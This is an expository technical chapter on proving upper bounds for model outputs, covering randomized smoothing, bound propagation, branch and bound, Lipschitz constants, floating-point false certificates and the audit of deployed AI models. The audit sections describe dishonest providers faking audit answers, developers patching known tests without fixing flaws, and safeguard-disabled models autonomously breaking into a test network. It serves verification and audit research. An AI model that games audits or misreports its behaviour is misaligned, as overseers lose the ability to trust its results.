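Averaging gives loose bounds when a model's outputs have a wide range. Suppose the outputs can lie anywhere from 0 to 50, but those for noisy copies of x lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and average 0.3. The Gaussian bound, computed by rescaling outputs to between 0 and 1, allows the average to reach about 3.3 on the original scale at a distance of one σ from x. If the range has no upper limit, this method gives no bound.

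Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replace the average with the median. Whether an output exceeds a given value is a yes/no question, so the earlier bound applies to the probability that it does. It follows that the median at any input within distance t of x is at most the percentile

Φ(t/σ)

of the noisy outputs at x. For t = σ, this is the 84th percentile, which is at most 0.4 in the example. In practice the user sorts a sample of noisy outputs and reads off a slightly higher one to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 queries, the 880th smallest output is a valid bound with more than 99.9% confidence.

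The median is insensitive to rare extremes. If f returned 50 for 15% of the noisy copies, the 84th percentile could still be 0.4. This is harmless if users receive the median, but it would be dangerous to treat 0.4 as a bound on f itself.

Chiang and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv3, a program that draws boxes around objects in photographs. They treated it as a black box, put a denoiser in front, and used 2,000 queries per image with σ = 0.25. Average precision, a standard score for such programs, fell from 48.7% to about 32%. They could guarantee a score of only about 4% against changes to the image of length up to 0.36. An attack within that distance lowered the share of objects found by 1.1%, so they think the certificate is loose. They concede that the guaranteed scores are far below what real applications require.

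### When every pixel can change

The Gaussian radii above are Euclidean. They are much smaller in the maximum norm, which allows every pixel to change a little. Changing all d input values by s moves the input a Euclidean distance of s√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only R/√d. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 0.0013 per value, about a third of one step on the 0-255 brightness scale.

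Researchers commonly test changes of eight brightness levels per pixel. Certifying a model against these changes requires a Euclidean radius of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy queries agree, σ has to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full brightness range.

In the maximum norm, no noise distribution does much better than Gaussian noise with the radius divided by √d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) derives this from the requirement that the guarantee hold for every f. The noise around x must overlap heavily with the noise around any allowed x′, since otherwise some f would have very different average outputs at the two points. A shift of up to s per pixel can have Euclidean length s√d, and keeping the overlap for such shifts in all directions requires noise whose variance per pixel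 grows in proportion to d.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* reaches the same conclusion under the mild condition that smoothing leaves some classifier able to distinguish inputs that are far apart. For ℓp distances, the certified radius is at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2, and at most a constant when p is 1 or 2. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds the same dependence on d for a broad range of common noise distributions.

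For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the proven upper limit on the Euclidean radius does not shrink as the dimension d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a proof that the radius is below 5/√d times a typical length of the noise, and infers that it shrinks with d. But that length is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. Cohen and colleagues add that larger images tolerate more noise before they become unrecognisable.

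These limits apply to certificates that use only the winning probability. Measuring more about f narrows the class of functions consistent with the query results. One method computes many statistics of the noisy outputs, but it is about 100 times slower. Another, double sampling, also queries the model under a second noise distribution. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) presents double sampling as refuting the common belief that black-box certification is intrinsically loose.

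### Smoothing for text

Smoothing doesn't require Gaussian noise, which can't be added to a word. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee for general noise distributions, including those on discrete data.

A simple version for text blanks out each word of a prompt with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and averages the model's yes/no answers (1 or 0) over many such copies. If someone replaces k words, all k are blank with probability 0.9^k, and the model then receives the same text as it would have without the replacement. The average therefore changes by at most 1 − 0.9^k, which is 0.1 for one word and 0.27 for three. If the model returns 0 on all of 688 blanked copies, then with 99.9% confidence, no replacement of three words can raise the average above 0.29.

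Blanking 90% of the words leaves a 20-word prompt with only two on average, too few for most tasks. Blanking half the words preserves more meaning, but then replacing a single word can change the average output by up to 0.5. If a paraphrase changes all 20 words, the average can change by up to 0.88 even with 90% blanked.

*Text-CRS* (2023) also covers changes in word order by adding uniform noise between −λ and λ to the words' positions. The model's average output under this noise has a Lipschitz constant of 1/(2λ). With λ = 10, moving words by four positions in total changes this average by at most 0.2.

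Other methods add Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which a user with only black-box access can't reach. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) does this, but its appendix gives the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(F) as σ when it should be 1/σ. For σ = 0.5, using the printed constant would make the certified radii four times too large.

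### Filters

Smoothing alters almost every model, even one that was smooth to begin with. The Lipschitz filters mentioned earlier leave such a model unchanged. For inputs of d bits and outputs between 0 and 1, a basic filter works as follows. Choose the largest change c to allow per flipped bit, and replace f(x) with

g(x) = the lowest value of f(y) + ck over all inputs y,

where k is the number of bits in which y differs from x. Flipping one bit of x changes every k by at most 1, so g changes by at most c. An isolated high output comes down to within c of its neighbours. The smoothness of g is certain and holds over all of X, whereas a smoothing certificate has a chance of error and covers one neighbourhood.

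The difficulty is the number of queries. Inputs that differ from x in k bits can't lower the result when ck ≥ 1, so the filter needs to query only those that differ in fewer than 1/c bits. With 784 bits, each answer takes 785 queries for c = 0.5, about 80 million for c = 0.25, and 3 × 10²⁰ for c = 0.1.

*Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* gives more elaborate filters that also stay close to f. With high probability, the share of inputs whose output they change is at most twice the smallest share any filter could achieve. The paper also proves that these filters use close to the fewest queries possible. If r is the output range divided by c, the number of queries needed for some functions is at least d/r raised to a power proportional to r, even for a filter that fails a quarter of the time. If the range has no limit, the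 number of queries grows exponentially with d.

The intended use is protecting privacy. A curator of medical records might run an analyst's program on the data and add noise to the result, in proportion to how much one person's record can change it. An analyst who understates that figure could submit a program whose output jumps when a particular person has a particular illness, and infer the diagnosis despite the noise. Checking the figure is computationally hard (NP-hard), even given the program's full description. A filter makes the check unnecessary, because the filtered program stays within the stated limit even if the analyst lied.

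## Bounds computed from the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute an upper bound on its output directly, without assuming a smoothness constant and without replacing the model with a smoothed one. A small network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLU units shows how much this can add:

f(x) = 10⁶ × [relu(x − 0.5 + h) − 2 relu(x − 0.5) + relu(x − 0.5 − h)], where h = 10⁻⁶.

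Relu replaces negative values with 0. The left unit switches on at x = 0.5 − h, and the output climbs from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5 the middle unit switches on and reverses the slope. At x = 0.5 + h the right unit switches on and cancels the slope, so the output stays at 0 after that. The spike is 1 high and two millionths wide. A thousand uniform random queries have about a 0.002 probability of hitting it, but anyone who can read the formula can work out where it is.

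### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation passes a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input. For x between 0 and 1, the output of the left unit lies between 0 and 0.5 + h, that of the middle unit between 0 and 0.5, and that of the right unit between 0 and 0.5 − h. The total is largest if the left and right units take their highest values and the middle unit is 0, which gives an upper bound of 10⁶. This bound is valid but useless because the method treats the units as if they could vary independently, although no single x makes the outer units large while the middle one is 0.

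More ordinary networks have the same problem. In 2021, Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then for any α between 0 and 1

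αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) gives these limits, although its formula mistakenly has u + l in the denominator. The method replaces a unit with its upper line if the unit raises the output, and with its lower line if the unit reduces it. The output is then at most a linear function of the input, which is easy to maximise over a box because the maximum has each variable at one end of its range. In deeper networks, the method repeats the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

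In the example, the upper lines of the left and right units add up to x, so f(x) ≤ 10⁶ × [x − 2α(x − 0.5)]. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is again 10⁶, but with α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 500,000. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, picks each α by a simple rule, and its successor α-CROWN searches for the values that give the tightest bound.

No choice of lines gets below 500,000 here. At x = 0.5, the limits for the separate units allow the outer two to add up to 0.5 while the middle one is 0. Shmuel and Katz call this limitation the convex relaxation barrier. Getting past it takes inequalities that involve several units at once, such as

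relu(x − 0.5 + h) + relu(x − 0.5 − h) ≤ 2 relu(x − 0.5) + h,

which holds for every x and immediately gives f ≤ 1. Finding such inequalities for every group of units in a large network takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few units where the separate limits seem loosest. On small digit classifiers, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more problems in 17% less time.

### Branch and bound

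The other way to tighten a bound is to divide the problem. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Compute a bound for the whole problem. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the calculation suggests as a violation. If the violation is real, stop and report it.
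3. If it is a false alarm, choose a ReLU unit and split the problem in two, one part where the unit is on and one where it is off. The unit is linear in each part and needs no approximation.
4. Repeat for each part.

Cutting the interval at all three kinks leaves four pieces on which f is a straight line, with maxima of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the maximum over the whole interval is exactly 1. With linear bounds, a single cut at x = 0.5 is enough. On the left, the middle and right units are off, and the left unit's upper line reaches h. On the right, only the right unit needs an approximation, and the total again peaks at h. Multiplying by 10⁶ gives U = 1 on both sides, and running the network at x = 0.5 confirms that it reaches this value.

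Cutting at the left or right kink instead leaves a bound of about 2. Because the choice of unit matters, verifiers estimate in advance how much each split would tighten the bound, often from quantities they have already calculated.

Interval propagation benefits much less from splitting. Where all three units are on, its bound for a piece of width w is 2w × 10⁶, although the true output is 0. Certifying an upper bound of 1.1 would take more than 900,000 pieces.

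A network with one input and n ReLUs in a single hidden layer has at most n + 1 straight pieces. With many inputs, the number of on/off combinations can grow like 2ⁿ. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it settles every problem given exact arithmetic and enough time, but the time needed may be impractically long.

### Lipschitz constants from the weights

The weights also provide the smoothness constant that queries cannot. Luo and colleagues give the basic rule that the constant of two composed functions is at most the product of their constants. In Euclidean distance, the constant of a layer of weights is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

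In the example, the first layer copies x to three units and has a norm of √3. The second layer has weights of 10⁶, −2 × 10⁶ and 10⁶, and a norm of 10⁶ × √6. The product of the norms is about 4.2 million. The true constant is 10⁶, the slope of the spike, so the product is a valid bound but about four times too large. With this bound, an envelope built from evenly spaced queries would need about 21 million queries to reach an accuracy of 0.1, compared with 5 million with the true constant.

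Such errors multiply across the layers of a deep network. Using 1 instead of the exact 1/4 as the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant in each of ten layers inflates the bound by a factor of about a million.

Power iteration, the common method for computing the spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small (Murray, 2026, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*). Gram iteration approaches it from above, so it is safer for a certificate.

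Tighter bounds come from analysing several layers together. Luo and colleagues list approaches that propagate bounds on derivatives, check whether consecutive layers stretch the same directions, or use convex optimisation or integer programming. For the spike, each unit's slope is 0 or 1, so the slope of f lies between −2 × 10⁶ and 2 × 10⁶. This halves the product bound, and ruling out impossible combinations of these slopes gives the exact constant, 10⁶. The constant for a smaller region can be lower still. For example, all three units are off between 0 and 0.4, so L = 0.

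A verifier can also bound the difference between two outputs directly. Fukuda and colleagues study global robustness, which means that any two inputs in a box that differ by at most ε in each variable have outputs that differ by at most δ. This δ bounds the modulus of continuity at distance ε in the maximum norm. Their method runs two copies of the network and tracks the difference between matching units. For the spike and ε = 10⁻⁷, they prove δ = 0.2 using linear limits, while the true value is 0.1. A supplier could publish such a number, and users with only black-box access could use it in their certificates.

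Some networks have no finite Lipschitz constant L. Dot-product attention, which transformers use to combine tokens, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. In a simple version with one number per token, the weight of xⱼ in the average for xᵢ is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If the three numbers are 0, a and −a, a small change in the first number changes the first output by about (1 + 2a²)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for a = 10 and more than 660,000 for a = 1,000. It grows without limit as a increases, so no single L works for all inputs.

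If the inputs are bounded, a finite constant exists. The inputs to a language model's first attention layer are bounded because they come from a finite table of token representations. The constant may still be too large to be useful.

### Why no method is always fast and tight

The weights provide the information that queries lack, but finding the maximum output can still take too much computation. Verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, so a polynomial-time method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time solution.

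Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that makes the difficulty concrete. It starts with a logical formula made of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions, such as "A or not B or C". Every logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. Each clause gets four ReLU units:

- Three units each add 1/3 to the output if one of the clause's conditions holds.
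- One unit subtracts 1/3 for every condition beyond the first that holds.

A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the nearest true/false assignment. The network's maximum is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once, and finding that number is NP-hard.

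The same construction shows that the maximum is also hard to approximate. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which at most 90% can. The network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A polynomial-time method that always certified a bound less than 11% above the true maximum would therefore distinguish the two cases. Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time method must return a bound at least 11% above the true maximum for some networks, even among those with a single hidden layer.

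Such networks might be rare if they all depended on exact coincidences among the weights, as the spike does. Random noise of about 0.0005 in the three units' thresholds would typically leave outputs of around a thousand, positive or negative, across the right half of the interval, where a single query would reveal them.

Soltanalian shows that noise doesn't help in general. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, is added to every weight and threshold in the logical network, the expected effect on the output is at most about 0.009m. The two cases lie m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side of the threshold that separates them. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the expected effect stays smaller than this margin in larger networks. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). If a sound and complete verifier had a polynomial expected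 running time on every network after such noise, randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

The theorem concerns the worst network an adversary could choose before the noise is added. Trained networks may be much easier to bound, and only experiments can show how much easier.

### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on trained networks comes from the verification competition described earlier. In the main track of the July 2026 contest, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violating input in 1,182. It combines α-CROWN with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The 94% figure somewhat overstates its performance, because 1,080 problems came from safeNLP, a set of tiny text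 classifiers. Without them, the share is 91%.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
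| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 problems, some of which change only a single pixel. The transformer problems change every pixel by up to one brightness level, and attention contains products and exponentials that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The organisers of several problem sets also removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so α,β-CROWN would do better on randomly chosen images.

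The ACAS Xu results show how much branching adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, proved 54 of the properties, while α,β-CROWN and several other tools with branching proved 139. Some of these problems took days to solve when researchers first posed them, but the 2026 time limit was 116 seconds each.

Some problems remain hard even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the contest, the proposer of one problem set ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. It failed to settle 2,994 of them, or 5%. The share of unsettled problems was 6.6% for one CIFAR-10 network and 14.3% for a wider version of it.

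The proofs for these classifiers cover changes that randomised smoothing handles badly. One CIFAR-10 network was right on 57.2% of test images, and provably right on 35.5% even if every pixel changed by up to eight brightness levels.

The organisers counted 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These counts include violations that a tool reported without a valid input, so not all of them are false proofs. A bug in how Agate wrote out violating inputs contributed to its total. The other five tools had no incorrect results. One of them, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 solved problems. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

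A verifier can also have no recorded errors because its proofs were never tested. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But almost none of the properties in that set fail, so there are few violating inputs that could expose a false proof. ACT's incorrect results elsewhere and its 24.5% on CIFAR-100 are reasons to doubt its perfect score.

VGG-16 was the largest network in the contest. Certification by a Lipschitz constant scales to larger networks because it needs only one constant for the whole network and one run per input. Murray cites recent work on models with a billion parameters. The results are useful only if the constant is small, which usually requires training the network for that purpose.

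None of the contest's problems involved verifying an entire large language model. In safeNLP, a separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify a two-layer classifier that takes those numbers as input. The proof covers every point in a box in this 30-dimensional space, but does not establish whether the language model maps a rephrased sentence into that box.

### Input dimension and network size

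For the two-level lattice networks, the task was to decide whether the output stays on one side of a given number for every input in a square. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 cases, and so did SobolBox, which uses only queries. With two inputs, queries can cover the square densely however large the network is. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, SobolBox proved nothing and found 203 of the 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found.

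The work required by query methods grows exponentially with the number of input variables, whereas interval propagation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Doubling the number of pixels in an image roughly doubles the computation for interval propagation, but it squares the number of queries needed for a grid with five values per pixel.

Bounds computed from the weights get looser as the network gets deeper and the input region gets larger. Wider regions leave more ReLUs that could be either on or off, and each may require a split. This is why most image problems in the contest allow only tiny changes around one photograph. Proofs covering every allowed input were feasible mainly for small networks or networks with few inputs. One set of problems tests whether safety properties of a control system hold throughout its range of states. α,β-CROWN settled all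 12 cases, which had two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

### Rounding error

Most verifiers treat a network as an exact mathematical function, but computers round numbers. The certificate U = 1 for the spike is false if a computer stores the network in 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32). Rounding moves the left unit's threshold from 0.499999 to about 0.49999899, and the output at x = 0.5 rises to 1.013. A verifier that reads the stored numbers would find this higher maximum.

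A bound computed from the weights might still leave out the rounding error from running the network. At x = 0.9, the three units contribute about 400,000, −800,000 and 400,000, which should cancel exactly. If the computer rounds each product to float32 before adding, the result is 0.03125 instead of 0.

Murray shows that formally verifying the certifier doesn't solve this problem. He examined a Lipschitz certifier whose implementation had a machine-checked proof and used exact fractions, so it made no rounding errors of its own. For each of three image classifiers, he found 30 certified inputs with a nearby input, between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ away, that the float32 network classifies differently. He found no such failures among ordinary test images at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

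A malicious supplier can make the failures much larger. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the combined effect at the output. The additions cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic, just as the three terms of the spike network cancel at x = 0.9, but in float32 they leave errors about a million times larger than before. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classifies differently. Similar changes to two other classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search was not exhaustive, so there may be more.

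Increasing L does not help, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray's certifier keeps the exact network's constant and separately bounds how much rounding can change the outputs anywhere in the neighbourhood. To certify an input, it requires the classifier's margin to exceed both effects combined. The certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. It certified nearly as many test images as before, except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network with a more precise run recovered most of the lost certifications. Murray proved the theory in the proof checker Rocq, but a separate Python program without such a proof issues the certificates.

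### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General verifiers don't use information about how a particular network solves its task. Gross and colleagues used the small transformers described earlier, which pick the largest of four integers, to test whether such information makes proofs shorter. They found from the weights that the attention layer gives each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the integers that receive the most attention to the output.

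One proof uses the structure of the attention layer to check only sequences with at most three different integers, namely the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all the simple sequences related to a more varied one, a convexity argument proves that it is right on that one too. Shorter proofs also use the pattern in the attention weights:

| Proof | Operations per model | Accuracy proved |
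|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simple sequences only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Attention pattern as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The savings grow with sequence length. According to the paper's formulas, going from four integers to ten would multiply the work of exhaustive checking by about 170 billion and the work of the simple-sequence proof by about six.

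These proofs bound average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% still allows any output on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so the shorter proofs, unlike exhaustive checking, don't provide a worst-case certificate.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to test explanations of a network, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. It cites two later projects that use the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

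The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices that the model multiplies together, and each simplification caused only a small error. But without knowing how the errors interact, they had to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, and the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless. Interval propagation fails on the spike for a similar reason, because it lets the three units take their worst values independently. A single inequality linking the units fixes the problem for the spike, but Gross and colleagues suspect that the leftover errors in a trained network often have no short explanation.

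## Audits of deployed models

Outside assessors rarely have the weights that such bounds require. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often get only black-box access to the leading AI systems, and only at the developer's discretion. Audits, meaning assessments by someone other than the developer, therefore usually rely on queries.

### What an audit finding proves

Suppose an auditor examines a lender's model that gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. The audit might produce any of these findings:

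| Finding | Example | What follows for the maximum | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure | One applicant scored 0.97 | It is at least 0.97 | Rerunning the model on that input |
| A rate | 2% of last year's applicants scored above 0.9 | It is above 0.9 | The mix of applicants |
| An upper bound | No applicant can score above 0.98 | It is at most 0.98 | A valid assumption, a check of every input, or the weights |

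Only the upper bound is a certificate. If the audit report omits the assumption behind that bound, readers can't distinguish it from the highest score found plus a margin.

One report can mix several kinds of finding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that an OpenAI model had success rates of 63% on easy hacking challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. These rates describe one set of challenges, and they probably depend heavily on which challenges were selected, since the model did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The report also counts dangerous abilities found, with the model solving 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once.

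The model solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite", but this does not put an upper bound on its ability, because more attempts or more computation might have produced a success. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, reported in 2026 that raising the limits on computation changes how capable a model appears in its tests.

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The institute gave the network strong security controls and did not plant a way in. It had access to versions of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. In each run, a model tried to break into the network without human help. A run could take hours and many queries.

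GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation. It adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

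The institute concluded that the two newer models can compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody planted. One successful run would have been enough to prove this for the tested conditions. The institute also warned that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs also imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 77% for further runs on the same network. They don't imply any particular rate for other networks, because the test covered only one. Twelve failures in 12 runs would show less, ruling out only success rates above about 22%, and only for the same instructions and computing budget.

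### The debate on access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only make queries have to guess which inputs matter, and so miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger. With the weights, auditors can calculate how to change an input to make the output worse. Many black-box attacks do this indirectly, by estimating the same information from many queries or by developing the attack on another model whose weights are public. White-box access also lets auditors train a model a little further to see whether abilities the developer suppressed come back.

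These methods find more failures, which raises the lower bound on the worst case but doesn't provide an upper bound. Casper and colleagues also look for evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. If no classifier could detect a user's politics from the chatbot's internal activations, the chatbot couldn't adapt its answers to them. Failing to find such a classifier is better evidence than a set of unbiased answers, but one the auditor didn't try might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of a model's internal mechanisms is hard to scale up.

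They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. In the earlier self-driving car example, a list of the roads used in testing would have given auditors a reason to test the car in snow.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what auditors cannot do without. The training data, the training procedure or the architecture alone don't determine a model's behaviour, since the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Only the trained model provides evidence about the system that people will use, so Cen and Alur consider black-box access the necessary minimum. They also credit it with advantages of its own:

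- It reveals little about trade secrets or private data.
- Auditors can test situations that haven't occurred yet.
- The same test works on models with different architectures, so auditors can reuse it after a redesign.
- Auditors can easily repeat queries, and a model can't misreport how it makes decisions, as the staff of a hiring department could.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always sufficient. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which a presumption stands until the evidence contradicts it. The choice of presumption determines which party has the burden of proof and what that party must prove.

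If the law presumes that more than 1% of inputs give outputs above 0.9, a supplier can overturn this at 95% confidence with 299 random queries that all return 0.9 or less. If the law presumes that at least one input does, the spike argument shows that queries cannot overturn this without an assumption about the model or a check of nearly every input. If the law presumes that no input does, the model passes unless the auditor finds one.

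Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks as auditors and varied the information they received. When the networks estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, access to the classifier's internal activations reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger auditing networks.

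Access mattered more for detecting a dishonest provider who answers a query with the model's output for a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditors rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. With only the model's yes/no predictions, the auditors scored about 0.50 however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw scores and all its hidden layers raised the auditors' score to about 0.69 on average.

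This weakens Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the model's behaviour in practice. That claim holds only if the provider answers auditors honestly. But each auditing network judged one answer at a time, and an auditor that can compare the answers it receives with those given to ordinary users might detect more.

Goyal and colleagues also trained auditors to recognise lies by language models. With access to one hidden layer and 100 conversations, the auditors scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to hidden layers. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. This drop matters for worst-case claims because the kind of failure to expect is not known in advance.

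### BAFA: a fairness audit with few queries

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, introduce Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), a black-box method for measuring whether a model works equally well for two groups. For a filter that scores comments for toxicity, they use the chance that a random toxic comment about a group scores higher than a random harmless one. If this is 0.90 for one group and 0.76 for another, the fairness gap is 0.14. BAFA estimates the gap as follows:

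1. Query the model on a small, varied sample of comments.
2. Train two substitute models that reproduce the observed scores to within a set tolerance. Make the gap as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other.
3. Treat the two gaps as the ends of an interval. If half its width is at most ε, report the midpoint and stop. (Here ε is the error in the fairness gap.)
4. Otherwise, query the comments on which the substitutes disagree most and go back to step 2.

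The envelope uses the same idea but assumes a known Lipschitz constant. BAFA assumes that some version of BERT, a small language model, can match the audited model closely enough.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a toxicity filter with a deliberately planted bias and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They compared it with stratified sampling, which draws inputs at random from each group:

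| Audited model | ε | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

Hartmann and colleagues summarise the saving as one order of magnitude, but it ranges from a factor of 1.4 to 41. The table shows when the average error over 20 repetitions fell below ε, which they could determine because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely on the width of the interval.

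The interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the toxicity filter, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which BERT matches poorly. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating such intervals as guarantees. The true gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

They describe the interval as a kind of certificate, but only for one metric, one input distribution and one moment in time. The interval does not bound the model's highest output, because the metric depends only on the order of the scores, and one extreme score among 50,000 comments hardly affects it.

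### When the provider updates the model

An update replaces the model with a different function, so auditors have to measure rates and prove upper bounds again. They can recheck a known failure with one query.

Suppose a provider updates its model every week, and each week an auditor makes 299 random queries and states that at most 1% of inputs produce an output above the highest one found. Each statement has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so we should expect up to two or three false statements a year. To keep the chance of any false statement during the year below 5%, the auditor needs 692 queries a week. The auditor also needs new queries each week because, as Casper and colleagues point out, developers who know the tests can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

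A certificate can still be used after an update if the owner proves a limit on how much the model's outputs changed. If the outputs of the old and new models never differ by more than 0.02, the old bound U plus 0.02 is valid for the new model. Proving such a limit requires access to the weights or an additional assumption.

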